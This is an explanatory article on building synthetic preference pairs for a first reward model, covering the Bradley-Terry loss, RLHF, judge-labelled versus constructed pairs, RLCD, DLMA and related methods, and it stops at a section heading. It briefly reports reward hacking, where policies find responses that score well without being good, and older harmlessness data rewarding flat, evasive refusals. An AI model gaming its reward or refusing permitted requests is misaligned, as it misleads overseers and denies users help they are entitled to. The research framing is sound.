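# Generating synthetic preference pairs to train a first reward model

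## What is a reward model, and why would its first training data be generated?

A reward model takes a query and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers mostly use it to train a second model, the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model can also pick the best of several finished responses without further training. Some papers call it a preference model, because people nearly always train it on comparisons between responses rather than on scores.

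Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response says to blot the stain, apply salt, rinse with cold water, and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone. The other says only "wash it". Few people could say whether the first response deserves a 7 or an 8 out of 10, but almost anyone can say it is better than the second. A preference pair consists of the query, the two responses and a label showing which response is better. A reward model typically trains on tens of thousands of these pairs.

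### From comparisons to scores

Getting scores out of comparisons takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to query $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

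When one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training then looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and dispreferred response $y_l$, the loss, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

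$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient on the score difference is 2.7 times as large (0.73 against 0.27). The larger gradient is useful when the label is right, but a wrong label produces one just as large. This is one reason to worry about label noise, the share of pairs whose label contradicts the true preference.

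The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score for one query leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss doesn't make a 4 for the wine stain comparable with a 2 for a tax question. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, which also come entirely from who beat whom.

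The reward model is usually a language model itself. Developers take one that already follows instructions and add a linear layer on top that outputs the score.

### The standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure in which reward models became well known. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It had three steps:

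1. Labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Labelers ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model became the policy. On a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, reinforcement learning raised the reward model's scores for its responses.

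In the third step, the policy maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting model. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately. Forty contractors supplied the human judgements. In testing, their colleagues preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

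Since 2022, RLHF has become one part of a longer process that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used fixed rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score general queries. It used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore still use reward models for qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness and tone, but limit their use even there.

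Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the loss above but replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The log ratio measures how much more likely the policy $\pi$ is to write the response than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Many recent recipes use generated pairs for DPO and never train a reward model, so some of the evidence about such pairs comes from policies trained on them rather than from reward models.

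### The cold-start problem

Step 2 of the pipeline requires comparisons, but none exist at a cold start, when a developer wants a first reward model for a task.

Human preferences are expensive and slow to collect. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one person provides a few hundred bits of preference information per hour, which is very little for a neural network to learn from. Labelers also need outputs to compare, which requires queries and a model that can already write passable responses to them. OpenAI lacked suitable queries for the first InstructGPT models because customers of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom submitted prompts phrased as instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues had labelers write some. For a new product, a language with few users or a rule that a company adopted last week, the queries, responses and labels may all be missing.

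A developer that adopts a new rule may already have many labels, but they were collected for a different objective. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. When Anthropic's crowdworkers had earlier picked the more harmless of two responses, they had often rewarded a flat "I can't answer that". Anthropic then decided that it wanted an assistant that engages with a harmful request and explains its objection, so much of the old data favoured the wrong behaviour. One of the paper's stated motives was to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changes.

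"Cold start" has a second meaning in recent papers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it refers to thousands of example reasoning traces on which DeepSeek fine-tuned its model before reinforcement learning. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) use it the same way for a reward model that writes out its evaluation as text, which they first fine-tuned on about 2,200 examples from a larger model. They drew those examples from an existing public set of preference pairs, so their project was not a cold start in the sense used here.

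### Label by judge

A generated pair needs a label showing which response is preferred. The label can come by judge, meaning a model compares the responses after they are written, or by construction, meaning the way each response is produced determines the label in advance.

*Constitutional AI* made the label-by-judge method widely known. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. This model wrote two responses to each prompt in a large set designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Because both responses came from the same model and prompt, their origin didn't indicate which was better.

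A separate language model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. Under one principle, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Normalising the feedback model's probabilities for the two options gave the label. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for (A) and 0.2 for (B) would give (A) a label of 0.75. With that label, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 1.1, whereas with a hard label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap widens. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When they let the feedback model reason in writing first, its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, and they had to restrict them to between 40% and 60% to get good behaviour.

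The procedure produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without human labels. It was still not a full cold start, because the reward model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the original assistant had been trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of that difference arose because the test instructions told them to prefer thoughtful responses to evasive ones, while the human harmlessness labels came from a period when evasive responses were rewarded.

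In 2024 there was reason to doubt that a model's verdict was a good enough label. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference set. It matched the existing label 52% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first, while reward models trained on the same kind of data reached 73 to 74%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Llama model scored 75% when it reasoned first. Model judges have improved a lot since. Hu and colleagues got 90% on RewardBench by just asking Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, to score each response, and 77% on the benchmark's successor, where each query comes with four responses.

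Developers have also learned to use judges more carefully. For the reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had its V3 model judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled. It then averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear margin, and made sure that preferred and dispreferred responses had comparable lengths across the whole set. This left 66,000 pairs.

### Label by construction

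Labeling by construction assigns a preference without comparing the responses. In the wine stain example, a developer asks a generator for a careful, complete answer and then for a lazy one, and marks the first as preferred before either is written. Opposed instructions like these are called contrasting prompts. Other methods have a stronger and a weaker model write the two responses, or have one model write a good response and then damage it. All of these methods assume that the process made one response better than the other. A judge can also mislabel a pair, but it reads both responses first. A constructed label can be wrong without anyone checking the texts, for instance when the "lazy" answer turns out to be short, correct and just what the user wanted.

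Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, put the choice between the two in mathematical form. Training on synthetic pairs, they observe, is like training on human-labelled pairs after giving each example a weight

$$\beta = \frac{P_{\text{synthetic}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)}{P_{\text{human}}(x, y_1, y_2, l)},$$

where $l$ is the label. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) The closer the weights are to 1, the less the synthetic data distort the training. With a judge, both responses come from the policy's ordinary output, so their probabilities cancel and only the label matters. When the judge chooses a response that people would almost never choose, the denominator is close to zero and the weight explodes. With construction, the label is meant to be right and the responses are the trouble: text written under an instruction to be bad is not text that the policy would ordinarily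 produce, and the weights drift from 1 for that reason.

The choice is therefore between noisier labels from a judge and less natural responses from construction. The derivation is biased towards construction because it assumes the constructed label is correct, ignoring cases where the generator failed to write a worse response. The choice also depends on how good the judge is. Giving up some naturalness for cleaner labels looks worthwhile if the judge is the 8-billion-parameter model of 2024, but less clearly so if the judge gets 90% of a benchmark right, at least on tasks that resemble the benchmark. For a new rule or a rare language, nobody yet knows how good the judge is, and measuring that requires some of the human labels that were missing in the first place.

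### Where the idea came from

Labelling pairs by origin predates its use for chatbots. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games from comparisons of short clips of play. To enlarge the first batch of comparisons, they paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of a human expert and marked the human clip as better without showing the pair to anyone. This added 1,000 pairs to a batch of 500 labelled ones. The extra pairs helped in the three games where exploration is hardest, but they made results worse in Breakout because the human players had never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

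Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the human comparisons. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy a few demonstrations. It then runs that policy with random actions mixed in at several rates, from almost never to always, and ranks runs with less randomness above runs with more. A reward model learns from these rankings through the same kind of loss as above. Policies trained on its scores beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks but lost badly in the ninth, Pong. Copying alone would have been unlikely to beat the best demonstration in so many tasks.

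D-REX tested its assumption against the true game scores and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise rose. This is easy to check in a game. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that the pattern may not hold in more complex domains, which surely include language, where there is no true score to check against.

For text, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built millions of preference pairs from existing web data (Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and reverted Wikipedia vandalism). They trained preference models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on small sets for the actual task. With only 500 task pairs, the training on web pairs clearly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did nothing for smaller ones. At 500 pairs, accuracy was also about five points higher when the web data taught the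 model only to tell good text from bad, rather than to rank the good texts as well. Their explanation was that a model trained on a detailed ranking from Reddit has to unlearn it before it can learn a different one.

In a further experiment, Askell and colleagues kept the well-rated human comment in each Reddit pair and replaced the other with text from a language model. This is almost the present form of label by construction, where the way a pair is made determines its label. Training on these pairs transferred better to two of the tests than training on the all-human pairs. Askell and colleagues suspected this was because both tests contained model-written text, and in one of them every wrong answer was model-written. A reward model that had learned to spot such text would score higher on those tests without being any better at ranking quality.

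## How do two opposed prompts produce a labelled pair?

When Askell and colleagues paired human text with model text, a reward model could fit the labels just by detecting which text a human wrote. *RLCD* (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) removed that shortcut by having one model write both responses, using contrasting prompts.

### From a query to a trained policy

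The developer needs a language model and a set of queries, but no labels. RLCD then has five steps:

1. Turn each query into a positive prompt, $p_+$, and a negative prompt, $p_-$.
2. Sample one response from each, $o_+$ and $o_-$.
3. Mark $o_+$ as preferred, without comparing the two.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

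Steps 4 and 5 are the standard pipeline. The new part is how the pairs come about.

In an example from their conference slides, Yang and colleagues start with a user's complaint that Joe is annoying. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, will write a reply if the text ends with "Assistant:". RLCD adds a description before the colon, "(harmless)" in the positive prompt and "(harmful)" in the negative one. The positive prompt produces a question about whether Joe might be having a bad day, while the negative prompt produces an insult about him. The reward model then trains on the complaint and the two replies, without the descriptions.

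When a judge labels the pairs, as in *Constitutional AI*, both responses come from the same prompt and are often about equally good. In one conversation from the harmlessness data, the user wanted to ruin someone's reputation with an accusation. LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, wrote two responses that both helped with the smear. Acting as the judge, it then gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, and about 60% of its labels were less decisive than that. With contrasting prompts, the same model wrote one response that warned about the consequences and one that urged the user on. Because the prompts determine the label, this method also skips the scoring pass, in which the judge has to read both responses in one prompt.

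### Writing the two prompts

These are some of the phrases that Yang and colleagues used:

| Task | Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | harmless, helpful response | harmful, unhelpful response |
| Harmlessness | simulating a very kind person | simulating a really evil person |
| Helpfulness | giving a helpful response | giving an unhelpful response |
| Story outlines | Here is a possible outline with some interesting twists and turns | Here is a very generic outline |

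The harmlessness task had 16 hand-written pairs of phrases, and one was drawn at random for each query. The helpfulness task had one pair and the outlining task had three.

Two rules guided the wording. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, or the labels will be wrong. The two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. If they don't, the responses will also differ in ways unrelated to quality, even if the labels are right.

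The second rule matters because of what the loss rewards. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two responses to one query, one from each prompt, and write $\pi(y \mid p)$ for the probability that the generator writes $y$ under prompt $p$. The probability that $a$ is the one from the positive prompt is

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid p_+)\,\pi(b \mid p_-)}{\pi(a \mid p_+)\,\pi(b \mid p_-) + \pi(a \mid p_-)\,\pi(b \mid p_+)} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid p_+)}{\pi(y \mid p_-)}.$$

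This has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, so with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, training converges to the score $s(y)$, up to a constant for each query. A response scores high if it is much more probable under the positive prompt than under the negative one. Quality affects the score only through the difference between the two prompts, and any other difference between them affects the score in the same way.

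*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which a reward model for image captions was trained on preferred captions written by people and dispreferred ones generated by the policy. The two sides therefore differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy. The model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance. When choosing the best of several captions, it picked a more hallucinated one in every setting tested.

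Yang and colleagues suggest that developers often gain more from matching the two prompts than from strengthening the contrast between them, because a few words in brackets already create enough contrast. They had to cut most mentions of politeness from these phrases because the policy soon learned to open its replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

The prompts follow the matching rule only loosely, since "a very kind person" and "a really evil person" differ in more than harmlessness. In conversations with earlier assistant turns, each prompt also gives those turns the opposite description, so a positive prompt presents a series of "harmful" replies followed by a "harmless" one. This increased the contrast, but it makes the two prompts differ from the first assistant turn onwards.

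### How often is the label right?

Yang and colleagues compared construction with a judge in a simple model of noise. Every response has a true quality on a single scale, and the responses to a given prompt spread around that prompt's average with a standard deviation of 1. The judge perceives each quality with a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the response that seems better. Construction goes by the prompt alone. If the averages of the two prompts are $\Delta$ apart, the difference in quality within a pair is normally distributed with mean $\Delta$ and variance 2, so

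$$P(\text{constructed label is right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In this model, the judge correctly labels 75% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. On near ties, where the true qualities differ by at most 0.2, it is right only 52.8% of the time because its errors are much larger than the difference. With prompts 3 standard deviations apart, labelling by construction is correct for 98% of all pairs and 57.4% of near ties.

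Construction does better on near ties, even though it doesn't use the text of the responses to label them, because when the prompts are far apart, a pair in which $o_+$ is slightly better is more common than one in which it is slightly worse. For a difference of size $d$, the odds that the label is right are $e^{\Delta d}$ to 1. With $\Delta = 3$ and a typical near tie of $d = 0.1$, the label is right 57.4% of the time. But near ties are rare when the prompts are far apart. They make up about 11% of pairs from a single prompt, but only about 1% of pairs from prompts 3 standard deviations apart, which leaves the reward model few examples from which to learn fine distinctions.

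Real prompts are much less than 3 standard deviations apart. To estimate how many labels were right, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and counted how often it agreed with the labels. The last column of this table gives the gap that would produce the measured accuracy, calculated by inverting the formula above.

| Task and generator | Judge's labels right | Constructed labels right | Implied gap $\Delta$ |
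|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 0.14 |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 0.66 |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 0.91 |

For helpfulness at 7B, a gap of 0.66 between the prompts gives about 51.7% accuracy on near ties, below the judge's 52.8% in the noise model. The prompts would have to be about 1.12 apart to match that judge. So the argument that construction also wins on hard pairs doesn't hold for the prompts Yang and colleagues used, if the judge is as good as their model assumes.

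LLaMA-7B was a much worse judge than that. For the noise model to reproduce LLaMA's measured 56% on helpfulness, the judge's error would need a standard deviation of about 5 rather than 1, and such a judge gets only 50.5% of near ties right. Construction keeps a small lead on hard pairs because the real judge was so poor. The noise model can't explain the harmlessness figures, since random error can't push a judge's accuracy below 50%, so LLaMA must have been making a systematic mistake. Yang and colleagues suspect that when the question asks which response is less harmful, the word "harmful" makes a small model more likely to choose the harmful one.

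These accuracies depend on the reward model used to measure them, which was only a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. Suppose it was right 75% of the time and its errors were unrelated to how the pairs were made. A measured 68% would then mean that 86% of the labels were right, and the gap would be 1.5 rather than 0.66. Its errors could also make the labels look more accurate than they were, for instance if it scored long responses higher and the positive prompt produced longer ones. The comparison between construction and judge is more reliable than either number alone.

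### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained policies for three tasks: harmless replies to provocative conversations, helpful replies to requests for information or advice, and story outlines for a given premise. Each task had about 40,000 queries from existing sources. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B generated the preference pairs, but the policy was always LLaMA-7B. In the main baseline, which followed *Constitutional AI*, the same generator produced two responses to an unmodified prompt and then judged them.

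For each comparison of two policies, people rated 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 chose the better output in 1,000 pairs. The human scores for the two policies add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. With pairs from the 7B generator, people scored RLCD's policy higher by 5.6 to 3.4 for harmlessness, 5.9 to 3.1 for helpfulness and 6.0 to 3.0 for outlines. With pairs from the 30B generator, its lead was small or absent, at 4.7 to 4.3 for harmlessness, 4.5 to 4.5 for helpfulness and 4.8 to 4.2 for outlines.

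The next table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred RLCD's policy to one trained on other data.

| Data for the rival policy | Generator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt for both responses, judge's labels | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary prompt for both responses, judge's labels | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Positive prompt for both responses, judge's labels | 7B | 81.2% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
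| RLCD's own pairs, judge's labels | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLCD's own pairs, judge's labels | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

People and GPT-4 disagree about the 30B outlines, and they chose the same outline in only 59% of individual pairs, so neither result is strong evidence. Some of RLCD's lead on helpfulness at 7B may also come from length, since its policy wrote replies more than three times as long as the rival's.

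The third row of the table tests whether RLCD wins because its positive prompt yields better text to learn from. Generating both responses with the positive prompt and letting the judge choose between them did no better than using the ordinary prompt, so the benefit must come from the contrast between prompts. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the judge's soft labels explained the gap, since LLaMA-7B rarely showed a clear preference. Rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1 made little difference, and RLCD still won 71% to 88% of the comparisons.

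Another baseline dropped the negative responses and fine-tuned the policy to imitate the positive ones. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's policy to this one in about 70% of harmlessness comparisons and 90% of helpfulness comparisons at 7B, though people rated the two almost equally harmless (4.51 against 4.49). These results don't isolate the effect of negative responses, because the baseline also replaces reinforcement learning with imitation.

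The reward models did less well than the policies' results would suggest. Yang and colleagues tested them on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. With the 7B generator, RLCD's reward model agreed with the people on harmlessness 52.4% of the time, against 35.6% for the one trained on the judge's labels. On helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 60.6%. With the 30B generator, they were 55.9% and 45.7% on harmlessness, but almost equal on helpfulness, at 66.7% and 66.2%.

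An accuracy of 52.4% is barely better than chance, yet people clearly preferred the policy trained on those scores. The test set may explain part of this, because it came from Anthropic's older harmlessness labels, which often favoured flat refusals. A reward model could disagree with those labels and still improve the policy. The number should still worry a developer starting without human labels, because without them nobody could have known whether the reward model agreed with people 52% of the time or 36%.

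The last two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison between labelling by construction and labelling with a judge, because only the labels differ. At 7B, relabelling the pairs with the judge ruined the data. LLaMA-7B was much better at writing a good and a bad response on request than at telling them apart afterwards. Most of construction's advantage was gone at 30B, where it was slightly ahead on harmlessness, about level on helpfulness and behind on outlines.

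Yang and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the judge's prompt also helped, but only at the larger model size, 30B. There, the reward model trained on the judge's labels agreed with people on harmlessness 57.0% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to RLCD's in 58% of harmlessness comparisons. Much of that preference came from a single stock reply, in which the policy apologized and offered to ask some questions. It gave this reply even to a user who had only mentioned taking a flight to Atlanta.

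### Asking for a score

If generators and judges both become less noisy as they get larger, prompts that suit a 7B model will produce needlessly easy pairs from a larger one. Yang and colleagues recommended weaker contrasts for larger models, but they used the same phrases for both of their models. A phrase such as "unhelpful response" is also hard to weaken by a controlled amount.

In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put a target score in each prompt. The positive prompt asks for a response that deserves 10 out of 10, and the negative prompt asks for one that deserves a lower score, such as 3. One practical reason to avoid a judge was that Mistral-7B gave about 80% of responses a 4 when asked to rate them out of 5.

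They trained Mistral-7B in three rounds with a variant of DPO, generating new pairs from the current policy each time. They raised the requested score for the worse response from 3 to 5 to 7, which made the pairs harder as the policy improved. (One passage gives the last score as 9, but the reported results use 7.) AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The length-corrected win rate on this benchmark rose from 23.4% to 24.2% to 25.9%. When they kept the requested score at 3, the win rate went from 23.4% to 22.8% to 23.7%. With Mistral-7B as its own judge, the win rate stayed around 20%.

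A gain of 2.2 points on one benchmark is modest support for narrowing the gap, and results on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, hardly changed. The better evidence is that the requested score works as a control, since an independent reward model gave higher average scores to responses written for higher requested scores. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the 10-out-of-10 responses are better, but it assumes that a response written for a given score tends to have about that quality, which is what a developer would want to check.

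Their Mistral-7B model had already been trained on UltraFeedback preferences, so this was not a cold start either. They report that this earlier training made the method work better, probably because the model could better predict what people like. They also had to delete responses that included their own score, for example by opening with a remark that a 10-score answer follows, because a reward model could have taken the label directly from that text.

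### Scoring a pair by its probability

Sampling is random, so even a well-chosen negative prompt sometimes yields the better response. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, proposed a way to find these pairs without asking a judge. Their method, DLMA, uses the contrasting prompts twice, first to write the two responses and then to score them:

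$$R(q, a_1, a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the query, $a_1$ is the response from the positive prompt and $a_2$ is the response from the negative prompt. To compute the score, the developer runs the generator over each response under both prompts and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a user hates a teacher and the reply begins "That is", the word "not" is more probable under a prompt that demands ethical behaviour, and "good" is more probable under a prompt that permits anything.

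$R$ is the same quantity as $s(a_1) - s(a_2)$ above, so DLMA calculates directly what an RLCD reward model estimates from thousands of samples. It has the same weakness, since $R$ measures how typical a response is of the positive prompt, regardless of what makes it typical. Liu and colleagues justify the score by assuming that a token improves the response to the extent that the positive prompt makes that token more probable, but they admit that this assumption may be too strong.

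They tested the score with Llama 2 models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful requests. These are the rates of agreement with GPT-4's choice:

| Method | Pairs the model wrote itself | Existing pairs in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B as judge | 55.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama2-13B as judge | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama2-70B as judge | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| Probability score, 7B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
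| Probability score, 13B | 81.6% | 54.4% |

The 7B model's probability score outperforms a judge ten times its size on the model's own text, but is close to useless on other text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the matching rule, because two responses from the same model differ mainly in the target quality, while responses from different sources also differ in other ways. For the same reason, the score can't replace a general reward model.

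The comparison in the first column is somewhat unfair to the judges. Contrasting prompts produced those pairs, and most of them had a positive $R$, so the score mostly repeated the label the prompts had already assigned. A rule that always chose the response from the positive prompt might have done nearly as well, but Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy. Their other evidence is more convincing. GPT-4 preferred the response from the positive prompt in 35% of cases (counting ties as a separate outcome) when $R$ was between 0 and 10, and in 80% when $R$ was above 30. GPT-4's choices also followed the score when both responses came from the same prompt, and the prompts therefore gave no label.

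DLMA then trains the policy with DPO, using the score $R$ to set how far apart the two responses should be. The loss is $-\log \sigma(m - 0.2R)$, where $m$ is the usual DPO difference between the preferred and the dispreferred response, and $R$ is limited to the range from −40 to 40. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, the gradient weight is 0.98 for a pair with $R = 20$, 0.5 for $R = 0$, and 0.02 for $R = -20$. Suspect pairs keep their original label but have hardly any effect at first.

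According to GPT-4, the 7B DLMA policy beat an RLCD policy on PKU-SafeRLHF in 43% of comparisons and lost in 25%. Those policies also differ in training method, because DLMA uses DPO and RLCD uses reinforcement learning, so removing only the score measures its value more clearly. The full method beat the version without the score in 30% of comparisons, lost in 17% and tied in 53%. Against a version without the contrasting prompts in the first step, it won 53% and lost 24%. The score is therefore a useful correction, but most of the benefit comes from writing the two responses under different prompts.

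The same kind of ratio works with two models instead of two prompts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) scores a response by how much more probable it is under an aligned model than under the reference model it came from, again adding up the differences token by token.

### What changes when the judge is good

RLCD, DLMA and score-conditioned prompts date from 2023 and 2024, and all compensate for small models that made poor judges. In the noise model, a better judge that labels 90% of same-prompt pairs correctly gets about 59% of near ties right. For contrasting prompts to label near ties as accurately, they would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and fewer than 1% of their pairs would then be near ties. With a judge that good, the developer can sample ordinary responses and keep the close pairs, as Yang and colleagues anticipated.

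Recent projects have mostly created pairs by rating sampled responses and selecting from them. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled several responses to each query from the model they were training. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rated them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and the developers built DPO pairs from responses with very different ratings. This gave them the large quality gap they wanted without a prompt that asks for bad text.

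*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark for reward models that score whole sequences of an agent's actions, and it deliberately includes pairs with close ratings. Three judges rated each sequence from 1 to 5. Median ratings differ by 1 in the near misses and by 2 or more in the easier pairs. A separate judge then compared the two sequences directly, and only pairs with a consistent verdict stayed in. In a human audit, two annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.86). This shows that people can agree on an answer for these pairs, which is necessary for trusting the judges on close calls but not enough to prove them right.

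In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), Cheng, Cheng and colleagues describe how they started with labels by construction and then abandoned them. They had Cantonese models with 8 and 30 billion parameters write two responses under an instruction to be extremely detailed and two under the plain prompt, and they labelled the detailed ones as better. A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored all the responses. With the 8B model, the plain response won on 54% of queries and the detailed one on 20%, with the rest tied, so the label by construction was wrong on almost three quarters of the queries that had a winner. They concluded that such labels don't measure quality and chose their pairs by score.

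Their prompts contrasted only weakly, since one asked for more detail and the other asked for nothing in particular. An explicit request for a careless answer would probably have given better labels. The 8B model also had an unusual fault, because earlier training had damaged its tendency to reason before answering, and the request for detail made this worse. But Yang and colleagues' first rule requires only that the positive prompt produce better responses, and here a prompt that looked sensible failed to do so, which nobody noticed until a judge read the results. Even a developer who prefers construction should have a strong judge score a sample of the pairs.

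Judging didn't prevent every mistake in the Cantonese data. Cheng and colleagues also required the preferred response to have the longer final answer. Their benchmark required single-letter replies, but the share of replies in that format fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after.

Contrasting prompts still make sense when the label records a feature that the generator can add on request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses them to train steering methods, which push a model's output towards a chosen concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but the positive prompt also requires the generator to include the concept, even if the result is not fully coherent. The label shows which response was written to contain the concept, so a judge would add little. Such labels would be poor for training a reward model of general quality, because the positive response may well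 be the worse answer.

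## Can a stronger and a weaker model supply the two responses?

A developer can give the same query to a stronger and a weaker model, prompt both to answer as well as they can, and mark the stronger model's response as preferred. The worse response then contains mistakes that language models make naturally, rather than deliberate ones produced by a contrasting prompt, so it looks more like the text that a reward model will later have to score.

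### Five generators in a fixed order

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), Kim, Bae and colleagues trained a reward model on such pairs and used it to build an assistant called ALMoST. They assumed that responses are better when the model is larger and when its prompt contains more or better example conversations.

The generators were base LLaMA models with example conversations in their prompts. Most of the prompts used the "HHH" (helpful, honest, harmless) examples that Askell and colleagues wrote. For the top generator, Kim and colleagues wrote three "Faithful" examples with longer and better formatted answers. To check the ranking, they had GPT-4 compare each generator with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on 80 questions, with the two answers shown in both orders.

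| Assumed rank | Model | Examples in the prompt | Wins against Alpaca-7B, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA-30B | 3 Faithful | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA-30B | 5 HHH | 39 |
| 3 | LLaMA-13B | 3 HHH | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA-7B | 3 HHH | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA-7B | 1 HHH | 12 |

The order holds except at the bottom, where the last two generators tie and a label between them is probably little better than chance. The quality of the examples mattered more than the size of the model. With the Faithful examples, LLaMA-7B won 52 comparisons, more than the 30B model won with the HHH examples. Going from one HHH example to five raised the 7B model's wins only from 12 to 15. Some of the advantage of the Faithful examples may come from the judge, since model judges tend to favour long answers and these examples were written to produce long answers.

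### The two filters

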